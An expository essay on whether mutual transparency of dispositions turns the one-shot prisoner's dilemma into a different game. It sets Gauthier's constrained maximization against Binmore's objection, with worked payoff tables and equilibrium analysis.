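# Does mutual transparency turn the one-shot prisoner's dilemma into a different game?

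## The prisoner's dilemma and what makes a game the game it is

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. It is probably the best-known example in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what all of them choose. Philosophers care about it because it seems to set individual rationality against the common good. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that people who can see each other's dispositions (their settled tendencies to act in certain ways) have reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they meet only once. The economist Ken Binmore and other critics answer that such people are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma. To judge between them, we need some idea of what makes a game the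 game it is.

The dilemma dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker, a mathematician, later added the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor makes the same offer to two bank robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

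### The payoffs and the case for defecting

We can replace the prison sentences with numbers that are higher for outcomes a player prefers. In the table below, the first player picks a row and the second player picks a column. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
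| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) uses these numbers, but for most purposes only their order matters. Any four payoffs will do if defecting on a cooperator is best, mutual cooperation second, mutual defection third, and cooperating with a defector worst.

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection yields one more whatever the second player does, so the first player can choose it without guessing what the second will do. Game theorists therefore say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. (A strategy weakly dominates another, a relation that comes up again below, if it never yields less and sometimes yields more.) The payoffs are symmetric, so the second player defects too, and they get 1 each when they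 could have had 2.

Looking for Nash equilibria gives the same result. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and this game has only four pairs to check. From mutual cooperation, either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. When only one player cooperates, that player gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting. From mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. It is also, as Apt remarks, the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient, which here means that it is the only one for which another outcome is better for both players.

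The dominance argument does not require either player to know what the other wants or whether the other is rational, because defecting is better whatever the other does. Talking would not help either. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, points out that a promise to cooperate is worthless here unless something enforces it, because each player gains by breaking the promise whether or not they expect the other to keep it.

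### Four things that specify a game

Specifying a game means stating who the players are, which strategies each has, what each knows when choosing, and what payoff each gets from every combination of strategies. Changing any of these makes it, strictly speaking, a different game, even if the people and the setting look the same.

The payoffs are the easiest to overlook. Bonanno illustrates this with *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven in the example, each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they share $100,000. If only one steals, that contestant takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Although this resembles a prisoner's dilemma, Bonanno calls it a "game-frame" rather than a game, because it specifies the players, choices and outcomes but not the players' preferences. If Sarah cares only about how much money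 she gets, stealing weakly dominates splitting, because it pays her more if Steven splits and makes no difference if he steals. If she would rather share the money than take it all, and would rather Steven get it than nobody, splitting strictly dominates. The rules and the prize are the same in both cases, but Sarah's different preferences make them different games.

So the numbers in the dilemma's table stand for everything the players care about in the outcomes, including any concern they have for each other. Someone who would feel too guilty to enjoy a payoff of 3 does not have a payoff of 3. (Whether people who become cooperative thereby change their payoffs is a harder matter, and much of the later dispute turns on it.)

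A payoff table doesn't show what the players know. Apt formally defines a game of this kind as a set of strategies and a payoff function for each player, with the background assumptions that the players choose simultaneously, that each wants the highest payoff available, and that all of this is common knowledge among them. Choosing simultaneously here means choosing without knowing what the other player has chosen, so the prisoners could confess at different hours and still play the same game.

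### What the dominance argument takes for granted

The argument for defecting compares the first player's payoffs one column at a time, holding the second player's action fixed. This makes sense only if the first player's choice doesn't affect the second player's. If switching from cooperation to defection would cause the second player to make the same switch, the right comparison would be along the diagonal of the table, between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and cooperation would be better.

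Game theory traditionally assumes that if one player changes strategy, the others do not change theirs in response. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call this assumption opacity. They quote the field's founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for whom the rules require each player to choose "in ignorance of the outcome of the choice of his adversary". Halpern and Pass think the assumption is often unrealistic. In their example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other, and each must first discuss the decision with its board, which may leak it. A firm that expects a leak to bring a lawsuit in return may have good reason not to sue, although suing would benefit it if the other firm's decision were fixed.

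The concept of a Nash equilibrium makes the same assumption. An equilibrium is a pair of best responses, and on the standard definition, a player who considers switching strategies keeps the same beliefs about what everyone else is doing. *Translucent Players* (2016) contrasts this definition with a more general one.

Two players' choices can, however, be correlated without either affecting the other. Suppose the accomplice in the next cell is a player's exact replica, certain to make the same decision. Some philosophers conclude that the player should cooperate, because the only possible results are 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The match need not be perfect. Let *q* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. If payoffs can be averaged, cooperation has an expected payoff of 2*q* and defection has 3(1 − *q*) + *q* = 3 − 2*q*, so cooperation has the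 higher expected payoff whenever *q* is above three quarters.

This calculation belongs to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one should expect on learning that one has done it. Causal decision theorists reply that my choice doesn't affect my replica's. Whatever the replica has decided, I get one more by defecting, so I should defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma reports that both views still have committed supporters. For a causal decision theorist, the dominance argument requires only that neither player's choice influences the other's, while for an evidential decision theorist it also requires that neither choice is evidence of the other.

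### Actions and strategies

An action is what a player does, which here is to cooperate or defect. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player will do in every situation that might come up. The two terms have been interchangeable so far because a prisoner who learns nothing before choosing faces only one situation, and a plan for one situation amounts to an action.

A strategy differs from a move once a player can learn something before choosing. *Morphisms of open games* (2017) defines a strategy in a game with successive moves as a function from observations to choices. In *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, Apt and Simon (2022) describe the game as a tree that branches at every move. A strategy assigns a move to every point where the player has the turn, including points that the actual play never reaches. Giving a player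 more information therefore also gives that player more strategies.

### Two altered games

Suppose first that a court fines every defector 2, in the same units as the payoffs. The actions and the information stay as they were. Only the payoffs change:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| First player defects | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

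Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields −1. Cooperation therefore strictly dominates defection, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. In each column of the original table, defecting yielded exactly one unit more than cooperating, so any fine above 1 makes cooperation strictly dominant, while a fine below 1 leaves a prisoner's dilemma in place.

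Penalties like this fine are an old device. Thomas Hobbes wanted a government strong enough to punish anyone who broke a promise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares this to armies that shoot deserters, which makes standing and fighting each soldier's best choice. Players who face the fine have shown that cooperation is rational in the game with the fine, but it would be odd to say they have shown this for the prisoner's dilemma.

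In the other example, the payoffs are the original ones, but the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. David Hume described a case like this in the eighteenth century. Two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help tomorrow in return for helping today, so gives none, and both lose their crops.

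The first player still has two strategies. The second player now sees one of two moves and can respond to each in two ways, which makes four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first player's move, or do the opposite.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

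This is a different game, with eight cells instead of four, and defection no longer dominates for the first player. If the second player is going to copy, the first does better by cooperating (2 against 1). But the second player has no reason to copy, because she gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating if the first player has cooperated, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the first player has defected. "Always defect" therefore weakly dominates her other three strategies: it is never worse than any of them and does better than each against at least one of the first player's moves. A first player who can work this out expects defection either way and so defects, getting 1 instead of 0. Apt and Simon confirm that the game has a single equilibrium, in which the first player defects and the second would defect after either move.

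Each player still gets 1, but the reasoning behind this outcome is more fragile because the first player now has to know the second player's payoffs and trust the second player to act on them. In the original game, the first player could ignore the second player's preferences and reasoning.

Letting one player see the other's move first can matter much more in other games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. When they play simultaneously, the game has no equilibrium in definite choices, because the loser would always have won by showing the other side. If one player sees the other's coin first, that player wins every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fine reverses the advice to the prisoners, but seeing the other's move does not. Establishing that a game has changed therefore does not settle how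 people should play the new one.

In the larger table, both players get 2 if the first cooperates and the second copies, which bears on Gauthier's proposal. A second player who could show beforehand that they were certain to copy would get the first to cooperate, and would end up with 2 instead of 1. Seeing moves doesn't make this possible, because the first player has to act before the second does. The first player would have to see what kind of player the second is.

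Gauthier's players can see each other's dispositions before either acts. Which element of the game, if any, does this change? Perhaps it changes only what they know, and they still choose between the same two actions for the same payoffs. Perhaps it gives them new strategies, because each can now respond to the other's disposition, or because they are really choosing their own. Perhaps people disposed to cooperate want different things, in which case the payoffs change as well.

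## Gauthier's argument that visible dispositions make cooperation rational

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier came to this subject through moral theory. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tries to show that it can be rational to accept moral limits on pursuing one's own interests. The obstacle is the standard economic account of rationality, on which a rational person always does whatever best satisfies their own preferences. Such a person might agree to rules that benefit everybody, but why keep to them when breaking them would serve their preferences better? Thomas Hobbes had a character called the Foole raise this question, and Gauthier tries to answer it.

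The people he has in mind need not be selfish. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, a lecture he gave at Stanford while finishing the book, Gauthier (1983) counts anyone who pursues their own values as an egoist. Those values can concern other people, as long as they don't simply follow from what those people want. This fits the broad understanding of payoffs described earlier.

### What Gauthier wanted from the dilemma

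Gauthier had once thought that the Foole's question had no answer. In the lecture he recalls reading a paper on morality and self-interest in Los Angeles, probably in November 1965, after which the philosopher Howard Sobel sketched a matrix and told him he was talking about the prisoner's dilemma. In his 1967 article "Morality and Advantage", Gauthier used the dilemma to illustrate a conflict between two conceptions of rationality, one individual and prudential, the other collective and moral. Neither seemed to override the other, and he concluded that a person who wants a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. In 1983 he quoted this conclusion and said he had been wrong.

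From then on, the dilemma served in his moral theory as the kind of situation in which self-interest itself gives people a reason to accept a moral constraint. Gauthier thinks such situations are common, and gives the example of ten people who can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, with every unit worth $1 to each of the ten. If all of them pay, each comes out $5 ahead. But if *n* of the others pay, a person who also pays gains *n* − 4 dollars and a person who doesn't gains *n*, so nobody pays and nobody gains anything.

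Gauthier rejects as a fallacy the immediate conclusion that self-interest defeats itself here. The group does worse than it could have done, but it doesn't follow that any member does worse than that member could have done, and each can fairly complain of being the victim of other people's choices. Persuading an egoist requires showing that this particular egoist would do better by being a different sort of person.

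Bringing in Hobbes's government would not help either. Its punishments, like the court's fine, change what the options are worth, and people can go on maximizing as before. Gauthier calls this an external constraint. He wants an internal one, which comes between a person's evaluation of the options and her choice and leaves the options and their values unchanged. If such a constraint is possible, his cooperators face the same actions and payoffs as anyone else in a prisoner's dilemma.

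### Why keep an agreement when breaking it pays?

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) retells Hume's story of the two farmers without the obvious reasons for returning a favour. The farmer whose crops ripen first is indifferent to her neighbour. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, where she is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again. Once he has helped her, helping him would only leave her worse off, so, as in Hume's version, neither helps the other.

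With the dilemma's payoffs, each of them gets 1. The farmer could get 2 if she could assure her neighbour that she would return his help. But he is a good judge of sincerity and she is a poor deceiver, so the assurance would have to be sincere. She can give it if she is someone who keeps her word, but not if she always does what gives her the highest payoff at the time, because then she knows she will have no reason to help him when his turn comes.

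Keeping her word has a real cost, because after he has helped her she could get 3 by going back on it. But only a farmer whom the neighbour trusts ever gets to choose between 3 and 2. As Gauthier says in the 1983 lecture, the egoist makes the most of his opportunities but finds that they are worse than a cooperator's. (By 1994 he was putting the point in terms of how a rational person deliberates, a revision that belongs with the question of whether someone still free to defect has reason to cooperate.)

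In the prisoner's dilemma neither player has the other's help in hand before choosing. Each must judge beforehand what the other is like.

### The two dispositions

The book compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always takes the action with the best expected result for itself, so it defects in the dilemma. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with those it expects to cooperate and to defect against the rest.

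Gauthier's full definition is more complicated because it has to cover agreements among many people, who may have many possible terms to choose from. It therefore requires that the terms be close to fair, and much of his theory concerns which terms rational bargainers would accept. This difficulty doesn't arise in the dilemma, because mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, simplifies the definition for two players, so that a constrained maximizer cooperates if and only if she expects more from cooperating than she would get from mutual defection.

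Suppose a player thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will cooperate. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. A straightforward maximizer therefore defects, but a constrained maximizer cooperates, because 1.6 is more than the 1 she would get if both defected. If she thought the chance was only 40 per cent, cooperating would have an expected payoff of 0.8, which is less than 1, so she would defect.

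So a constrained maximizer knowingly passes up a better expected payoff. Gauthier insists that she isn't just a subtler kind of egoist, writing in the book that constrained maximization is "not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise" (quoted in MacIntosh 1989, *Two Gauthiers?*). She isn't building a reputation either. In the lecture, Gauthier holds that even a person who knows she will face a situation of this kind exactly once in her life has reason to become a conditional cooperator, provided she and the others can reliably identify one another's dispositions.

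### The payoffs under full transparency

Now suppose mutual transparency, so that each player correctly sees the other's disposition before acting. Two straightforward maximizers both defect and get 1 each. When a straightforward maximizer meets a constrained maximizer, the straightforward maximizer defects, the constrained maximizer foresees this and defects too, and they get 1 each. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other, cooperate, and get 2 each.

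| | Second player is a constrained maximizer | Second player is a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| First player is a constrained maximizer | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| First player is a straightforward maximizer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs 3 and 0 no longer occur, because they require one player to defect while the other cooperates, and that never happens when these two dispositions are fully visible.

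The derivation of the 2s has a gap, however. If each of us will cooperate only if we expect the other to, it doesn't follow that either of us will. As Mintoff points out, we may each wait for a sign from the other and end up defecting, which is consistent with both our dispositions. One could instead define a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with exactly those she believes to be constrained maximizers, but that definition is circular.

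Mintoff discusses a solution suggested by the philosopher Richmond Campbell. It defines a constrained maximizer partly by what she would do if the players moved one after the other, as in the second of the altered games above. She would reciprocate cooperation when moving second, and when both players choose simultaneously, she cooperates with exactly those she believes would reciprocate too. Two constrained maximizers can see this about each other, so both cooperate. A straightforward maximizer would defect when moving second, so constrained maximizers don't cooperate with him. With a definition like this, the table is correct.

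Gauthier compares the expected payoffs of the two dispositions. If the other player is a constrained maximizer with probability *p*, a constrained maximizer expects 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, while a straightforward maximizer gets 1 whoever the other player is. The constrained disposition has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* is above zero, and the two do equally well if *p* is zero.

### From the disposition to the act

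The whole argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If players can see each other's dispositions, being a constrained maximizer pays at least as well as being a straightforward maximizer, and sometimes better.
2. So it is rational to adopt the constrained disposition.
3. Actions that express a rational disposition are themselves rational.
4. So it can be rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

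Premise 1 follows from the table, so its critics have to dispute the table's assumptions. One objection is that there are more than two dispositions to choose from. For example, if some people cooperated with everybody, a straightforward maximizer would get 3 from each of them and a constrained maximizer only 2. Another is that real people are much harder to read than the players in the table.

Some critics question the move from premise 1 to premise 2. Gauthier has each person look for their best disposition while treating everyone else's as fixed. Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on one's own, and Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. These objections cannot reverse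 the ranking in the table above, because a straightforward maximizer gets 1 there whatever the other player's disposition, and a constrained maximizer never gets less than 1. They could matter with more players, more dispositions or poorer visibility.

People don't usually choose their dispositions, and in the book Gauthier calls the choice a "heuristic device". He aims to show that having the constrained disposition serves a person's ends better than having the other one, however she came by it.

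Gauthier claims that constrained maximizers' choices are rational, as well as the disposition behind them. He needs premise 3 to get from the disposition to the choices. Without it, he would have shown only that a cooperative disposition is worth having, as a bad temper might be if it scared off thieves. Someone could accept that and still say that each act of cooperation is irrational.

MacIntosh questions this premise. When two transparent constrained maximizers meet, each expects the other to cooperate, and each could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. The book describes rational choice as the fullest satisfaction of one's present preferences, and by that standard defection seems rational here. MacIntosh thinks the answer depends on what a disposition is. If it is a mechanism that makes people cooperate whatever they want at the time, it is hard to see how their cooperation can be rational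 or voluntary. If it is a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, their cooperation is rational and voluntary but not constrained, because they are doing what they most want to do.

A person could also accept the first three premises but dispute the words "in a prisoner's dilemma" in the conclusion. Binmore does so because he thinks players who see each other's dispositions are playing a different game. Someone who thinks that becoming cooperative changes what people want could also dispute those words, because the payoffs would then no longer be those of a prisoner's dilemma.

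### Translucent people

Gauthier doesn't believe that people are transparent. For real people he claims only what he calls translucency, which lies between being transparent and being impossible to read. Koons (1994) explains it as each person's having a reasonably good chance of identifying what type of decision-maker anyone else is. (Halpern and Pass also speak of translucent players, but theirs may leak a particular decision, as in the case of the two firms, whereas Gauthier's reveal a settled character.)

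With translucency, a constrained maximizer can make two kinds of mistake. If she takes another cooperator for an egoist, she defects, and they miss the chance to get 2 each. If she takes an egoist for a cooperator, she gets 0 where a straightforward maximizer would have got 1. She is therefore no longer certain to do at least as well as a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier claims in the book that constrained maximizers can expect to do better so long as they form a significant proportion of the population and are reasonably good at identifying one another and at not being fooled. In the lecture, he accepts that whether people can manage this is an empirical matter. He adds that cooperators have good reason to get better at reading others and at making themselves readable, since both skills bring them more cooperation.

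Partial visibility also makes it possible to pretend, which transparency had ruled out. An egoist who could pass for a constrained maximizer would get 3 when playing a real one. Gauthier admits that pretence may sometimes be the rational policy, but denies that it always must be, because other people may be too good at detecting it or the psychological strain of keeping it up may be too great. This seems right, but on this argument someone who could fake the disposition reliably and without much strain would have no reason to acquire the real one.

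## Binmore's objection that players who see each other's dispositions play another game

In *Social Contract II* (1988), the economist Ken Binmore says he shares Gauthier's larger aim, a theory of the social contract for people moved by rational self-interest. But he denies that such people could have reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. His *Why all the fuss?* (2015) calls the analysis of the game trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. It begins with his mother asking him what would happen if everybody behaved as he did. As a boy he would silently reply that he wasn't everybody, and that if his behaviour wasn't going to affect anyone else, it didn't matter to him what would happen if it did. The dominance argument for defecting has the same form, because it holds the other player's action fixed whatever I do.

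### A claim about people and a claim about games

Binmore accuses Gauthier of the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", but it isn't obvious what the fallacy is. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), a defence of his book *Natural Justice* (2005), Binmore uses the name for the claim that people can reliably signal their strategic dispositions to each other, whether by involuntary facial expressions or otherwise. He finds this idea in Gauthier's book, in Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason*, and much earlier in Charles Darwin, who considered it at length and rejected it. Binmore refers readers to his *Playing Fair* (1994) for game theorists' reasons for rejecting it, and adds that any newspaper is full of examples of successful deceit.

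If this is a mistake, it is one about human psychology, and evidence about how well people read each other could settle the question. It would not affect the case of full transparency, where Gauthier assumes that the players see each other correctly.

Binmore's other objection would hold even if everyone were perfectly transparent. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, reconstructs it from *Playing Fair* and an earlier paper, "Bargaining and Morality" (1993). Once we have specified a game, the background assumptions and the chosen solution concept (Nash equilibrium, for example) determine how rational players play it. Anything else that might affect their play belongs in the specification. So if players can commit themselves to a strategy credibly and at no cost, the description of the game must include that ability. Orthodox game theory can represent it without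 new rules of rationality.

In the base game, each player chooses an action without knowing the other's, and the other's action stays the same whatever they choose. In Gauthier's comparison, each player sees the other's disposition, and their action depends on what they see. The strategies and the information are therefore different, though mutual cooperation is still worth 2 to each player unless cooperative people come to want different things. "Be a constrained maximizer" isn't a strategy in the base game, where players can only cooperate or defect and have observed nothing they could respond to. Showing that this disposition is rational in a game that allows it therefore doesn't show that cooperation is rational in the base game.

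The objection has two premises. The first is that strategies and information help determine which game people are playing, as the ordinary definition of a game implies. The second is that Gauthier's argument depends on a player's disposition affecting what the other player does.

Gauthier's own reasoning supports the second premise. He compares two arguments about which disposition is better for transparent agents. As Sobel describes it, Gauthier rejects the argument for straightforward maximization and endorses the one for constrained maximization. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that the rejected argument takes the probability that others will cooperate as fixed, while the endorsed argument makes it depend on the agent's own disposition.

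Let *P* be this fixed probability. A straightforward maximizer then expects 3*P* + (1 − *P*) = 1 + 2*P*. A constrained maximizer who cooperates expects 2*P*, which is 1 less. If she thinks cooperation unlikely, she defects too and does equally well. Defecting also beats cooperating by 1 in each column of the base game, so the argument that Gauthier rejects is the dominance argument again. He gets a different answer only by letting other people's cooperation depend on the agent's disposition, and on Binmore's view this changes the game.

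### The disposition table as a game

We can analyse the table of dispositions like any other game. Two constrained maximizers get 2 each, and every other pairing gives both players 1. The following table compares what a player gains or loses by switching alone in this disposition game and in the base game.

| Starting point | Switching alone in the base game | Switching alone in the disposition game |
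|---|---|---|
| Both players cooperate, or both are constrained maximizers | from 2 to 3 | from 2 to 1 |
| Both players defect, or both are straightforward maximizers | from 1 to 0 | from 1 to 1 |

In the disposition game, a constrained maximizer facing another loses by switching, so that pair is a Nash equilibrium. Two straightforward maximizers are also in equilibrium, because switching would leave either player's payoff unchanged. A pair with one of each isn't in equilibrium, because the straightforward maximizer could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by becoming constrained. Letting players choose at random adds no further equilibria. If there is any chance that the other player is constrained, being constrained is strictly better, so a player would randomize only if certain that the other was straightforward. The other would then do better by becoming constrained.

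The game therefore has two equilibria, but the one in which both players are constrained maximizers is more attractive, because the constrained disposition weakly dominates the straightforward one. It yields 2 instead of 1 against a constrained maximizer, and both dispositions yield 1 against a straightforward maximizer. Adopting it carries no risk and requires no trust in the other player, because a player who does so gets at least the 1 she would have got otherwise.

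An orthodox game theorist can therefore recommend constrained maximization here and defection in the base game without changing their idea of rationality. The recommendations don't conflict, because a player who abandons mutual cooperation in the base game gets 3 at the other's expense, while a player who stops being a constrained maximizer reduces both players' payoffs to 1. Causal decision theorists rejected this comparison along the diagonal in the case of the replica, but they can accept it here because the other player sees the change of disposition and responds to it.

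Weak dominance, however, is a less powerful reason than strict dominance. Someone who is certain that the other player is a straightforward maximizer gains nothing by being different. A whole population of straightforward maximizers could also persist for a long time. Defending other equilibria against his critics, Binmore says that evolutionary pressure is zero by definition at a Nash equilibrium and works very slowly near one. A single constrained maximizer among straightforward ones does only as well as they do, and she gains an advantage only when she meets another constrained maximizer. So even if adopting the disposition is good advice for a person, a population may not adopt it.

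### What makes the disposition stick?

In the disposition game, a player can't be seen as a constrained maximizer and then defect against another one, because choosing a disposition also determines the action.

Suppose the players see each other's dispositions and then each decide freely whether to cooperate. This game has two stages. Defecting in the second stage can't change what the other player saw in the first, so it gives a payoff one higher than cooperating whatever the other does, just as in the base game. If both players are rational in the orthodox sense, they defect and get 1 each, whatever dispositions they displayed.

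Binmore had already raised a version of this difficulty in 1988, in *Social Contract II*. He remarks that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one, and credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that commitments need something to enforce them. He agrees that we could design better societies if people could bind themselves unbreakably, and that people would often find it in their interests to do so. But he thinks it indefensible to assume they can do this without a suitable enforcement mechanism. Saying that a natural law makes them keep their commitments doesn't help, because then we need to know what enforces that law.

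If the disposition binds Gauthier's players, for example through a mechanism of the kind MacIntosh describes, they are in the disposition game, and orthodox theory already explains why they should be constrained maximizers. If it doesn't bind, they still have a prisoner's dilemma to play after inspecting each other, and according to orthodox theory they should defect. Gauthier wants neither option, because his constrained maximizer is supposed to be able to defect and to have a reason not to.

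Beckmann thinks this requires an agent who makes two levels of choice, one about how to choose and one about what to do. The choice about how to choose partly settles what the agent does, but what she does is still in some sense a choice. Current game theory can't represent such an agent. He doesn't think this limitation is permanent, but he thinks Gauthier would have to say much more precisely when a rational agent may act against her preferences. Otherwise the theory of rational choice stops being useful.

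### One chooser or two

Franssen thinks Gauthier's reasoning may fit only a lone rational newcomer among rule-followers. He argues that when two rational actors face each other, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

The number of choosers hardly matters with full transparency, but it matters more once players can make mistakes. Suppose a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator one time in ten, and makes no other mistakes. She gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average against him, and he gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

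| | Second player is a constrained maximizer | Second player is a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| First player is a constrained maximizer | 2, 2 | 0.9, 1.2 |
| First player is a straightforward maximizer | 1.2, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Neither disposition dominates the other any more. A player does better by matching the other's disposition, getting 2 instead of 1.2 against a constrained maximizer and 1 instead of 0.9 against a straightforward one. Both matching pairs are still equilibria, but now a player who switches alone from either pair is strictly worse off. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses a disposition at random and is constrained with probability one ninth.

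A newcomer to a population of rule-followers can still work out what to do. If a proportion *p* of the population are constrained maximizers, the constrained disposition has the higher expected payoff when 2*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) is greater than 1.2*p* + (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one ninth. Two rational people who are both choosing a disposition can't take *p* as given, because each one's choice depends on a guess about the other's. They might both become constrained maximizers, but they might equally both remain straightforward, and they can't work out which to expect from Gauthier's calculation.

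*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds that the players must not only be able to detect each other's dispositions, but also have common knowledge of how well each of them can do so. This makes it even harder to regard visibility as something we can add to a prisoner's dilemma without changing the rest of the game.

One could avoid the problem of two choosers by assuming that nobody chooses. On an evolutionary interpretation, people have one disposition or the other, and the more successful one spreads. Beckmann finds traces of this approach in *Morals by Agreement*, but warns that it addresses a different question from Gauthier's. An evolutionary model may explain how constrained maximizers came to exist. Gauthier's theory is supposed to establish what an agent ought to do, and it doesn't make sense to ask that about an agent in an evolutionary model.

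### Dilemmas that constrained maximizers cannot face

Sobel (1991), in *Constrained Maximization*, reaches a conclusion that sounds very much like Binmore's. He proves that some prisoner's dilemmas that real people and straightforward maximizers can face are impossible for constrained maximizers. If someone is about to face such a dilemma, acquiring the constrained disposition won't help them deal with it.

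Sobel holds that a prisoner's dilemma requires both the usual order of payoffs and that each player be certain that the other's actions are causally independent of their own. In a note, he says he has argued elsewhere, along similar lines, that even standard prisoner's dilemmas are impossible for constrained maximizers who think the other player is somewhat more likely than not to cooperate. With the payoffs used here, a constrained maximizer on Mintoff's simplified definition cooperates if 2*P* is greater than 1, that is, if she thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. If Sobel's result carries over to that definition, it excludes from the prisoner's dilemma exactly those players whom Gauthier expects to cooperate in it.

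This would help Binmore, but his own objection concerns what the players can see and respond to, while Sobel's condition concerns what they believe. Sobel's result also depends on the details of Gauthier's definition, which Sobel thinks has other defects. For example, constrained maximizers would do no better than straightforward ones in some prisoner's dilemmas, and they might be unable to decide what to do in some coordination problems. He sketches revisions that would reduce these problems but have drawbacks of their own. Binmore's objection applies to any disposition that works by being seen, however the definition is worded.

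Joseph Mendola's 1987 criticism of Gauthier's book may have anticipated part of Binmore's case. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* credits the same point to Mendola and to Binmore's "Bargaining and Morality". That isn't enough to attribute this objection to Mendola as well, because Binmore has more than one complaint about Gauthier, and Mendola's title, "Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Two Kinds of Rationality", suggests a dispute about rationality more than about which game people are playing.

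### Is this only a dispute about a name?

Binmore's objection may seem to succeed only by definition. That would probably not embarrass him, since Beckmann reports that he describes game theorists as "closet mathematicians" who are quite happy to state tautologies. Still, we can let Gauthier call the transparent game a prisoner's dilemma and see what follows.

If we call any encounter whose four outcomes have the usual order of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the players can see, then transparent constrained maximizers do cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But whether it is rational to cooperate in one then depends on what the players can see and whether they can bind themselves. Binmore can correctly say that defection is rational when neither player's choice affects the other's, and Gauthier can correctly say that it is rational to be a constrained maximizer when dispositions are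 visible and binding. The orthodox theory of rationality implies both claims.

If the players are choosing dispositions, Gauthier loses a result he wanted, whatever we call the game. He hoped to show that a rational person sometimes passes up the action with the best expected payoff. In the disposition game, adopting the constrained disposition is the choice with the best expected payoff, so a straightforward maximizer who could adopt it would. This is why Beckmann concludes that changing the game would dissolve the dilemma instead of solving it.

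A defender of Gauthier could reply that the base game, in which each player chooses in complete ignorance of the other, is a fiction. People nearly always know something about those they deal with, and perhaps nobody has ever played the base game. Binmore's advice to defect would then be correct, but nobody could ever apply it. I think this is the best defense of Gauthier, since he wanted to give actual people a reason to be moral.

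Binmore agrees that people rarely face the bare game in everyday life, but he thinks this is because they usually meet again and can punish anyone who defects. He argues that subjects bring habits from these repeated games into the laboratory, which is why somewhat more than half of them cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. He cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran an experiment among the Orma, an East African people, in which each person could contribute to a common fund. Her research assistants immediately recognized it as the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for things like schools. Harambee penalizes people who don't contribute, and Ensminger suggests that her subjects may have been following its rules even though the experiment had no such penalty.

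Binmore cites two surveys of experiments on public goods, both of which found that when subjects play repeatedly with new partners, 90 per cent end up contributing nothing. He concludes that people eventually adapt to the game they are in. This is good evidence against the idea that people simply like to cooperate, but weaker evidence against Gauthier, because the experiments concealed the players' characters from each other and so didn't test what they would do if those characters were visible. Gauthier and Binmore's dispute over which game people play outside the laboratory is therefore not about names but about whether visible character or the prospect of future dealings makes cooperation worthwhile.

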